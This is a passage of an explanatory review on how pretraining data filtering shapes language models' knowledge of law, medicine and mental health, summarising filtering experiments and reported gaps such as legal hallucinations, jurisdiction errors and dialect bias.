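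The emphasis on mathematics and code may have lowered the finished Olmo 3 model's scores in other subjects. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 61.9 on a group of mathematics tests and 39.7 on code, compared with 53.9 and 20.5 for its predecessor, OLMo 2. But its scores on two medical tests were lower, falling from 62.2 to 53.8 on MedQA and from 60.2 to 57.6 on MedMCQA, and its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell by 1.4 points. The two models differ in many other ways, including their later training, so the topic weights may not be responsible for these changes.

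### Legal and medical collections from outside the crawl

Weights can only rebalance the pages that survive cleaning. Developers can add text that a web pipeline loses or never collects by obtaining it directly from courts, governments and research archives. The table lists some of the best-known open collections.

| Collection | Legal text | Medical text | Main jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2021) | 51 GiB of court opinions | 90 GiB of research papers and 19 GiB of abstracts from PubMed | United States |
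| Pile of Law (2022) | 256 GB of opinions, contracts, regulations and legislative records | None | Mostly United States, some Canada and Europe |
| MultiLegalPile (2023) | 689 GB in 24 languages | None | 17 jurisdictions, mostly European |
| Common Pile (2025) | Court opinions and government documents, within 8 TB of openly licensed text | PubMed research papers | Mostly United States, some United Kingdom |

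A GiB is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte. PubMed is the United States government's index of biomedical research, and a related archive, PubMed Central, holds full papers.

The Pile gave these sources far more weight than they have on the web. It repeated some of them, so court opinions made up about 6 percent of the training text and PubMed about 17 percent. Corpora have since grown much faster than the supply of such documents. The Pile's court opinions come to perhaps 13 billion tokens, about the same as the FreeLaw collection in *K2-V2*. That is roughly 0.2 percent of a 6-trillion-token budget. It is less than a tenth of the Crime & Law text in Chen and colleagues' web data, but it consists entirely of judgments.

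Most of the legal text comes from the United States, where federal court opinions are free of copyright, and where volunteers and universities have digitised older state cases. MultiLegalPile adds text in the official languages of the European Union. None of the four concentrates on India, Nigeria or Singapore, and language filters may already remove some of those countries' English-language judgments. The collections are also snapshots, so an opinion stays in them after a later court overrules it. The Common Pile includes American cases going back to the colonial period, and a model may be trained on both an overruled opinion and the one that replaced it, without any sign of which is still good law.

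Some developers leave these collections out. The pretraining data for *Olmo 3* consists of web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, with no separate source of court opinions or PubMed papers. The team reasoned that a small source has little effect among trillions of tokens and is better saved for midtraining, a shorter phase that follows. But the listed midtraining sources are mostly mathematics, code, general questions and answers, and worked reasoning, with no dedicated legal or medical collection either.

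The academic PDFs supply some of what is missing, but the team filtered them too. It removed documents that tie medical, financial or other sensitive details to a named person, unless the document was of a type meant for the public. This rule should remove a patient's leaked medical file but could keep a published case report. Later rules removed PDFs in which tables made up more than 30 percent of the document or numbers more than 20 percent. Those rules probably removed drug-dosing tables and sentencing grids.

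Adding a collection also disturbs the weights a developer has already chosen. To save computation, the *Olmo 3* team froze the proportions among its web topics and recalculated only the balance between that block and each new source. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut works best when the new text and the frozen topics affect scores on different tests. Court opinions would probably overlap with Crime & Law, and PubMed with Health, so a developer who added either would do better to recalculate the weight of the overlapping topic too.

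Mental health has no obvious equivalent of these collections. PubMed contains a great deal of psychiatry and psychology, but it is written by researchers and clinicians. A public archive of therapy sessions on the scale of a case-law archive is hard to imagine, because therapists have a duty to keep sessions confidential, whereas courts publish their proceedings as a matter of principle. Researchers have gathered smaller sets of forum posts for specialised models such as MentalBERT (2021), a small language model trained further on posts from Reddit's mental-health forums. In law, even a large collection like the Pile of Law includes lay questions, taken from Reddit's legal-advice forum.

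General collections of Reddit posts, such as the one in Dolma, are probably the largest source of peer-support writing outside the crawl. *Olmo 3* lists no Reddit source in its pretraining mixture. In midtraining, the team used 5.9 billion tokens of Reddit material, but the threads came from forums on academic subjects, and a language model rewrote them as multiple-choice questions.

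## Training experiments that remove, keep or add medical and legal text

To find out what a model fails to learn when pages are discarded, researchers have to train models with and without those pages. Counting the discarded pages isn't enough, because the remaining pages may contain the same information. Wettig and colleagues raised test scores by changing the proportions of all topics at once, and Maini and colleagues removed unsafe pages on every subject, so neither experiment isolates the effect of legal or health text.

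Five other studies come closer, and four of them report separate results for medicine. Only one removed legal text, and it did not test its models on law. None of the five removed mental-health text and measured the effect.

### Removing medicine while keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that know biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, because small models know too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. In early trials on ordinary FineWeb, even the largest models had done poorly on medical tests. This is informal evidence that the educational filter helps small models learn medicine, despite the health text it discards.

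The experiment's definition of medicine is based on the medical exams used as tests. It covers symptoms, diagnosis, treatment, drugs, physiology, infectious disease and neurology. It excludes "psychiatry, mental illness, or psychology", along with public health, pregnancy and wellness. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing mental-health text, although the filter probably caught some, such as passages on the side effects of lithium.

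Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They took one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude models describe its features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. They counted a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600 features at all. In "insert the catheter", for example, the label should cover the whole phrase, not just "catheter".

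This method took too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines two language models, one that processes text forwards and one backwards, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computing depending on what comes before and after it. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 against the autoencoder's labels on FineWeb-Edu pages. A similar classifier for whole documents reached 0.94 against labels from Claude.

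The document classifier's higher score doesn't make it the better filter. It flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77 percent of all documents contained at least one medical token, so it also let many scattered mentions through.

Token filtering targets only the medical tokens on a page and keeps the rest. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In masking, the model reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model doesn't see it. They varied the strictness of the filters on models with 521 million parameters. When token and document filtering made models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering did less harm to their prediction of biology papers.

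The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model would after about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The exact figure of 7,000 probably means little, because it requires extending the unfiltered models' curve below the smallest model trained. By the usual formula, the largest model used only roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. The researchers acknowledge that this measure also favours token filtering, because a model that has never had to predict medical words will be bad at predicting them regardless of what it knows.

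They therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on exams. With either kind of filtering, scores on two medical exams fell to around chance. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and left other subjects unchanged. The models also wrote free-form answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded. Models trained with token filtering were correct 10 or 20 times less often than the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures). Document filtering reduced correct answers by less.

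Some of the wrong answers drew on subjects the filter had left in the training data. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave an answer that listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked whether diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye, can be corrected, the model trained with removal gave an answer that discussed therapy, empathy and understanding. These are single answers from weak models, but they suggest that a model lacking training in one subject can produce fluent nonsense drawn from another.

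### Deliberate removal and ordinary filters

Rathi and Radford's work is the strongest evidence that removing a subject's text can remove most of a model's knowledge of it. They tried to remove all the text on their subject, while quality filters leave some in. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for example, kept about 11 percent of the Crime & Law text in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted.

The text a filter misses probably matters a good deal. When some of the classifier's labels were flipped at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective. A developer who begins with a loose quality filter and tightens it later, as the Solar Open team did, may therefore preserve some of what a strict filter would have removed from the start. This is an inference, because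 neither experiment involved a quality filter.

A model without medical knowledge could still learn to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering was poor at telling the two apart and also refused many ordinary requests. The token removal result seems to conflict with that of Maini and colleagues, whose model became slightly less safe after they deleted unsafe pages. Rathi and Radford suggest that a missing subject is easier to recognise than a harmful tone, because the model only has to separate words it was trained on from words it wasn't.

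Models with 61 million parameters trained with token filtering were much worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. If the same holds for suicide, a model trained without text on the subject could learn to refuse every question about it, but would struggle to distinguish someone asking how to support a friend from someone asking about methods.

### Dropping whole collections

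In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on variants of C4 and the Pile. For one set of models, they left out one group of sources from the Pile at a time to measure what each group contributes. They then trained each model briefly on questions that people had typed into Google and tested it on 27 sets of questions.

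The table gives the percentage change in scores compared with a model trained on the full Pile.

| Text left out | Data remaining | Biomedical questions | Average over all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 91% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| PubMed | 85% | −5.8 | −1.2 |
| Academic | 87% | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Books | 93% | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Social | 99% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Common Crawl | 73% | −4.6 | −4.8 |

Removing PubMed from the training data lowered performance on biomedical questions more than removing any other source. Removing Common Crawl, which isn't a medical source, lowered it almost as much. Longpre and colleagues think that general web pages and books cover so many subjects that they partly make up for a missing specialist collection. Court opinions might be harder to replace, since few web pages reproduce a judge's reasoning in full, but the experiment can't show whether they are.

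The 0.6 percent loss from removing legal text means that this text contributed little to answering questions about other subjects. None of the question categories was law, so the result doesn't show that a model can do without court opinions. The removed category was probably broader than case law, since court opinions make up only about 6 percent of the Pile and the researchers removed 9 percent.

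Small changes in the table deserve little weight. Leaving out legal text appeared to improve answers to questions about books by 3.8 percent, and leaving out academic text appeared to improve answers to academic questions by 2.2 percent. It's hard to see why either effect would be real, and chance could easily produce differences of this size because the researchers trained only one model per variant. The 5.8 percent loss without PubMed stands out because it is larger and occurs where one would expect.

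Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 at several levels of strictness. Their quality classifier came from Google's PaLM model and favoured text similar to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Their toxicity classifier was Perspective. The changes are percentages relative to unfiltered C4.

| Filter | Data remaining | Biomedical questions | Average over all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, light | 91% | +6.1 | +2.5 |
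| Quality, medium | 73% | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Quality, strict | 46% | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Toxicity, light | 95% | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, medium | 76% | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −2.5 | −2.7 |

Removing the 9 percent of pages with the lowest quality scores improved biomedical answers, but most of the benefit disappeared as the filter became stricter. The gain is surprising because the same classifier gives PubMed low scores. Evidently, a classifier that gives low scores to medical papers can still improve what a model learns about medicine from the web by removing junk pages.

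Removing only the most toxic 5 percent of pages appeared to harm biomedical answers about as much as removing 39 percent. Losing data can't fully explain this, because the light quality filter removed more text and helped. Perhaps the most "toxic" pages included frank discussion of bodies, sex and injury. Longpre and colleagues didn't check this, and they trained only one model per setting, so the pattern could be partly noise.

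### Choosing which medical pages to add

A page's quality is a poor guide to whether a developer should use it to teach a model more medicine.

In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on more than a trillion tokens. They trained it on between 2 and 75 billion more tokens, with 10 percent of the text from a medical source and 90 percent from the ordinary mixture. For comparison, they trained the same starting model further on the ordinary mixture alone. Continuing from an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one for every source.

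One source was web text filtered by medical value. The researchers adapted the FineWeb-Edu method to score pages on a 5-point scale for how accurate and well organised their medical information was. When they added only the top-scoring pages, the model did worse than with no added medical text. They then tried cut-offs from 2 to 5 in steps of half a point, and 2.5 worked best.

The generous cut-off of 2.5 admitted 28 percent of FineWeb-Edu, well above the 18 percent of documents that Rathi and Radford's classifier labelled medical, so the added text must have included many pages about biology or health in a loose sense. Ostapenko and colleagues suspect that the top-scoring pages were too similar. The original model also predicted those pages better, which fits the idea that it had less to learn from them.

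The lower cut-off of 2.5 could matter for mental health because it could admit a layperson's clear account of depression. The scoring prompt gives its fourth point for material such as treatment protocols and clinical guidelines, which a patient's account is unlikely to contain. No one has tested whether such accounts passed the filter or whether they helped.

Ostapenko and colleagues had a small Llama model rephrase the highest-scoring medical pages, partly as questions and answers. The rewritten text helped more than the filtered web pages after a little training but less after more training, probably because it was less varied. A developer who tested only short training runs would therefore have chosen the less useful source for longer runs.

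In the same study, the researchers also trained a model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine, to which they had added questions in the style of MMLU. This considerably raised its scores on medical multiple-choice questions when it was asked for a letter, but had no visible effect when it was scored on the text of each answer. Some of what looks like medical knowledge on such exams is therefore familiarity with the format, and the same must apply to the law questions in MMLU.

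### Filters for a medical encoder

Huang and colleagues compared filters for training encoders. These models learn by filling in hidden words, and developers use them for jobs such as finding drug names in a patient's record rather than for writing text. For each filter, the team trained a small encoder from scratch on 20 billion tokens. They tested each one on seven French medical tasks, five that involved finding terms in text and two that involved classifying texts.

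Besides educational value and subdomain, they tried a filter based on medical vocabulary:

density = characters in medical terms / all characters

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter keeps a page if at least a tenth of its characters belong to terms such as the names of diseases, drugs and body parts. The win rate in the table is the average share of tasks on which a model beat each of the others. The last column is the F1 score for sorting clinical cases by type of diagnosis, the task on which the filters made the most difference.

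| Filter | Words kept | Win rate | Diagnosis task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all health pages) | 7.2 billion | 45% | 56.7 |
| Biomedical and clinical subdomains | 1.2 billion | 51% | 63.5 |
| Educational score of 4 or more | 1.6 billion | 40% | 65.6 |
| Density of 0.1 or more | 2.5 billion | 66% | 67.4 |
| Density of 0.2 or more | 0.8 billion | 58% | 69.8 |
| Educational score of 4 and density of 0.1 | 0.9 billion | 69% | 68.7 |
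| Clinical subdomains and density of 0.2 | 0.3 billion | 53% | 70.6 |

No filter was best on every task. The strictest one in the table scored highest on diagnoses but was mediocre overall, and unfiltered text scored highest at finding terms in drug information. Apart from the diagnosis task, the best filter for each task beat unfiltered text by about 3 points or less, so the win rates make the differences look larger than they are. The strict filters also left so little text that it had to be repeated dozens of times during training, which may have lowered their scores.

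Filtering for educational value alone produced a lower win rate than no filtering, but better results on diagnoses. Huang and colleagues argue that educational pages use lay terms, which dilutes the vocabulary an encoder needs. A chatbot has different needs, so these results are no reason to expect the filters to rank the same way for chatbots.

These filters tend to remove writing about mental health. The five biomedical and clinical subdomains exclude patient education, the class whose description mentions mental well-being. The density filter also removes pages in everyday language, and about 69 percent of the health pages in the French web corpus have a density below 0.1. The widower's post about panic attacks and antidepressants would probably be among them unless it named many drugs. None of the seven tasks was devoted to mental health, so the scores wouldn't show the loss.

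The best training set combined filtered pages with pages that a language model had rewritten to include more medical terms. But the rewriting introduced mistakes. In a sample of 501 rewritten pages, another language model flagged 9 percent for invented facts, and the researchers checked by hand and found that most of those flags were right. One rewrite reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

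On a harder test with real clinical notes from Doctolib, the team's best encoder had an F1 of 79.4, compared with 78.6 for a general French encoder with no special medical training. The careful selection of medical text added less than one point. The encoders had only 110 to 150 million parameters, and each had further training on labelled examples before the test, which can hide differences in what they learned earlier.

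### Training on what filters discard

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough computing power should discard any text at all. In their sample of Common Crawl, the rule about common English words kept 50.4 percent of tokens, and the English filter kept 28.2 percent. The RefinedWeb rules, which combine these with several others, kept 13 percent. The full DCLM pipeline, which includes deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2.1 percent.

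The larger models eventually did better when trained on the whole sample than on any of these versions, as was also true with the repetition filter. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on the whole sample, except perhaps when compared with the DCLM version.

The design favours unfiltered text in one respect. The DCLM version kept only about 14 million of the sample's 670 million tokens, so a long training run repeated them hundreds of times. The researchers did this deliberately to study what happens when good text runs out, but it means the result reflects the scarcity of good text as much as the value of poor text.

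They also added text that was certainly bad, either random strings of letters or real web pages with the words in random order. Both kinds made small models perform worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with moderate amounts of shuffled text than without it, presumably because related words still appeared on the same page. A support thread full of fragments and quoted replies is far more orderly, so if a large model can learn from shuffled pages, it can very likely learn from the thread.

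Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose the text covers k unrelated subjects and the model has room for r patterns. The lowest error it can reach is

lowest error = noise + σ²₍r+1₎ + … + σ²₍k₎

Each σ² is the amount that one pattern contributes to prediction, ordered from largest to smallest. A model without room for every pattern loses the ones that contribute least. Since a pattern's contribution depends partly on how common its subject is, patterns from rare subjects such as tenancy law would tend to be lost first. Removing junk helps a small model by freeing room, but it doesn't help a large model that already has room for every pattern. Real language models are much more complicated, so the formula illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

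The experiment's main scores average how well the models predicted general web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks, and it didn't measure law or health separately. Medicine appears only in a check on the data, in which the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords matching medical genetics exam questions and had GPT-5 mini read them. On average, 2.8 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. They ran the same check for astronomy, biology and world religions, but not for law.

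Law could be a harder case. Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text to do harm when it states falsehoods in the same form as truths, such as repeated claims that Copenhagen is the capital of France. Overruled judgments, repealed statutes and outdated treatment advice all take this form. More text might therefore help a model handle legal language but make its statements about current law less reliable, though nobody has tested this.

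### From small models to large ones

These experiments all used models far smaller than the leading ones. Some of their findings would probably hold for larger models, but others reverse within the range of model sizes that researchers have tested.

The harm from removing a subject almost completely is likely to persist as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, it grew steadily from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters because larger unfiltered models learned medicine faster than the filtered ones did. But the researchers warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from documents that a user or search tool supplies.

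The ranking of filters is much less stable. In Ostapenko and colleagues' study, the order of the medical sources changed with the amount of training alone, and in Mohri and colleagues' study, unfiltered text went from worst to best. The training this took increased with the size of the sample. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the same change would take 10^30 operations for the whole of Common Crawl, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Even so, discarding unusual legal or personal writing probably does more harm as models grow.

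Some effects barely show up in small models. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text from different years and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers. Each year of mismatch between the training text and the test lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.4 points on average, and a 20-million-parameter model's by less than 0.1. Further training on text from the same year as the test didn't remove the loss. An experiment on small models could therefore easily miss the damage done by out-of-date statutes.

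Another obstacle is that small models can be too weak for exams to show any effect of filtering, as Rathi and Radford found when they gave medical exams to models below 1.8 billion parameters. A small experiment on law would have the same problem, so it would have to measure how well models predict judgments or the text of correct answers. Continuing to train a 7-billion-parameter model may be the most practical way around this. Researchers could add court opinions to one copy's training data and ordinary web pages to another's, then test both on legal problems in an unfamiliar format. The same comparison would work for support-forum posts if someone first built a test of how well a model understands the people who write them.

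## Gaps in models' knowledge of law and mental health, and how far filtering explains them

Some weaknesses in finished models resemble the gaps that filtering would leave. The models make more mistakes about obscure court cases than famous ones and about Australian law than Californian law, and they rate people lower for writing in African American Language (AAL). These weaknesses alone are poor evidence of filtering, because the relevant text may be rare on the web or behind a paywall, or later tuning may have changed how the model answers.

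### How often a fact appears and how well a model recalls it

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with 10,000.

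People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions are probably not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full dataset, which suggests that those documents had improved the first model's answers. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so removing those documents made little difference.

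These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a filter lowers a model's score on legal facts. BLOOM gained about 10 points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept about 11 percent of Crime & Law text, so a legal fact might lose nearly nine-tenths of its mentions, which would lower the score by about 10 points. The loss is much smaller if the developer trains on the same number of tokens either way, because most of the discarded pages would not have been used anyway. Crime & Law's share of the text fell only from 3.1 to 2.2 percent, and the resulting 30 percent drop in mentions would lower the score by about 1.5 points. Both estimates assume that legal facts behave like trivia and that the filter treats all legal text alike. If it removes judgments more often than crime news, the loss would be larger for case law.

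The amount of text can vary far more than that. If 10,000 web pages discuss one judgment and 10 discuss another (invented figures), the same slope predicts a gap of 30 points even without filtering.

The choice of filter also seems to have little effect on which facts are common. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had in four corpora: the Pile, C4, a collection of Reddit-linked pages and the English part of BLOOM's training corpus. The rankings correlated at 0.94 or higher, although developers had built the corpora in very different ways. The rankings might differ more for questions about local tenancy rules.

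Later work supports the link between how often a fact appears in training data and how well a model recalls it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this link across languages in the open model OLMo, starting early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) found that, among models trained on Wikipedia, larger ones learned frequent facts better, but size made little difference for facts that appeared in fewer than 100 passages.

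The leading models store much more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text leading up to the fact and asking it to fill in the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent. Recalling the facts in answer to ordinary questions was harder. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3 percent of those, compared with 84.6 percent for the most-visited pages. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by about 20 points for the least-visited pages and 11 for the most-visited.

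Models of this size may therefore have learned a rare fact but struggle to retrieve it. But quality filters generally favour Wikipedia, and developers often add it separately, so the same may not be true of a district court judgment, which could be missing from the training data altogether.

### Law across courts and countries

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) provide the baseline for law in *Large Legal Fictions*. They asked GPT-4 and three other models more than 800,000 questions about American federal cases, sampling 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of court. Some questions were only about which court had decided a case, and others were about its central holding. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the overall rate of false answers, or hallucinations, ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2.

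The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. For three of the four models, error rates dropped sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, as measured by citations. The models also did worse on the oldest and newest cases than on those from the 1950s and 1960s.

Scarcity of text explains most of this pattern, since people write far more about famous cases than obscure ones. Filtering could strengthen the pattern if it discards judgments but keeps articles about them, because a model would then learn mainly about the cases that attract articles. Neither scarcity nor filtering explains why the models did worse on the D.C. Circuit than on any other circuit, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court.

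Some errors had more to do with how a model responded than with what it had read. Dahl and colleagues asked models for the year in which a case had been overruled, using cases that never had been, and most of the models often supplied a year. Llama 2 almost always rejected false premises, but often by wrongly claiming that the case or the judge did not exist.

More recent tests compare countries instead of levels of court. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 Reddit requests for legal advice into neutral scenarios and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to cite and summarise a relevant law, and two lawyers checked the results. The error rate was 45 percent for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. The rate of major errors was 24, 37 and 46 percent, respectively.

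In their answers about Sydney, the models cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act 33 times and made mistakes in 39 percent of those answers. They cited the New South Wales tenancy act 32 times and made a mistake every time, though some mistakes may have been as small as a wrong subsection. There is no obvious reason for a quality filter to keep more text about one act than the other, but the federal act applies to the whole country and probably gets more coverage. Curran and colleagues suggest that coverage also explains the gap between cities, since California has 39 million people and New South Wales 8 million, but they couldn't check the training data. California also collects much of its law in a few large codes, which may make the right law easier to find. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 78 for London.

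Newer models do very well on multiple-choice questions. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the law of China, California and Germany. The table gives their accuracy on questions about one jurisdiction, the quality of the sources they cited for those answers (as an F1 score), and their accuracy at matching each conclusion to the right jurisdiction when all three appear together.

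| Model | China | California | Germany | Citations | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 60.0 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 60.6 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 89.6 | 57.1 | 50.3 | 12.1 |

The near-perfect scores are partly due to how Yang and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer and cited suitable sources, and legal reviewers then approved it. This probably excluded questions that are hard for such models.

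GPT-5.6 answers nearly all the single-jurisdiction questions correctly, so missing text can't easily explain why it does so badly at matching. The low citation scores are more compatible with filtering, since exact section numbers appear mostly in statutes, judgments and legal commentary. But further training on CrossLex questions substantially improved small models' citations. These models may have needed practice in citing as much as more legal text, though the training could also have taught them the citations directly.

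*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that Gemini did better on legal tasks in English than in other languages, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly outperformed 1.5 Flash.

### Precedents and looking things up

Models seem to know statutes better than precedents. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam essays. The models got 66.9 percent of the precedents and 14.8 percent of the laws wrong. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, made more of these errors than the other models tested.

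Results from India fit this pattern. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four objective law exams, by an average of 8 to 25 marks. On written papers, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total. Model and human answers scored about the same on advocacy and ethics. On leading cases, four graders put the human answers ahead by 12 to 18 marks and the fifth scored them equally.

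Filters could contribute to this weakness if they discard many judgments. But a legal system also has many more precedents than statutes, so each precedent gets less coverage, and much of the commentary on them is in subscription databases. The exam results do show that Gemini has learned a great deal of Indian law, even though language detectors give Asian websites lower scores.

A model that searches for the law before answering depends less on its training text. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval, which gives the model documents from a search, helped with rare facts when the search found the right document. But in CrossLex, retrieval produced only limited gains on a score that combined answers with citations. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports that prominent law firms were still filing court documents containing hallucinations in April 2026. It also suggests that people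 without lawyers may get more false answers because they describe their problems in everyday terms.

### Harsher judgments of AAL speakers

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, asked 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to decide hypothetical trials. The only evidence was a text by the defendant, in either African American Language (AAL) or standard American English, and the prompts never mentioned race. The models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases for AAL and 62.1 percent for standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 percent of cases for AAL and 22.8 percent for standard English.

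African American Language (AAL) makes up well under 1 percent of the open corpora that researchers have checked, so scarcity and filtering are both plausible causes. But Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting AAL and more prejudiced against its speakers. If models were prejudiced only because they were trained on too little AAL to understand it, the larger ones should have been less prejudiced.

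The researchers propose instead that filters cause harm by what they leave in. Web text contains stereotypes about AAL speakers, including parodies of the dialect. Filters and tuning on human feedback remove much of the open racism, but developers take no comparable steps against these subtler associations. Filters could also remove native speakers' writing while keeping the parodies.

Nobody seems to have repeated the verdict experiments on newer models. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 frontier models act as jurors and found them harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to the juror's. That experiment varied defendants' backgrounds and the style of their statements, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dialect.

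Tests of other judgments show that the bias persists. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same short texts in both varieties. All 19 were less likely to call the AAL version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and more likely to call it angry, by 15 points. Törnberg wrote the texts by adding AAL features systematically. The gaps may be exaggerated if the texts contain more of these features than ordinary writing, since Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more features.

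Later tuning probably explains part of the pattern. In Törnberg's tests, the models rated people with Black-associated names as slightly more hireable than people with white-associated names, but AAL speakers as much less hireable. Developers may have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. Tuning can also add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models, which score answers during tuning, often give lower scores to text close to AAL.

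*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated two dialect versions of a tweet more differently when comparing them directly than when rating each one alone. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias for some traits, though less consistently in direct comparisons. Whatever originally caused this bias, developers can therefore reduce some of it without changing the pretraining corpus.

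Evidence from Nigeria also counts against scarcity as a full explanation. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found that ten open-weight models linked AAL and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words about tenants, neighbours and roommates than they did standard American English. The models favoured standard Nigerian English over American English for tenants, though not for closer relationships. Standard Nigerian English is presumably much rarer than American English in these models' training data, so rarity alone doesn't produce negative associations. The dialect's social prestige seems to matter too. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may not match how people really write, although two native speakers checked them.

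### Exam psychology and counselling replies

Exams mostly test the kind of psychology that filters keep. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025) contains about 2,252 exam questions for counsellors, on subjects that textbooks and encyclopedias cover well, such as abnormal psychology and counselling methods. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) argues that tests of knowledge alone can't properly assess a model's abilities in psychology.

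*PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which is based on Australian professional standards, combines 1,568 multiple-choice questions with 7,056 open-ended ones written from the point of view of patients, practitioners and others, such as parents. A model trained on clinicians' writing but little by patients might do better on the multiple-choice questions than on the open-ended ones, but poor conversational tuning could produce the same gap.

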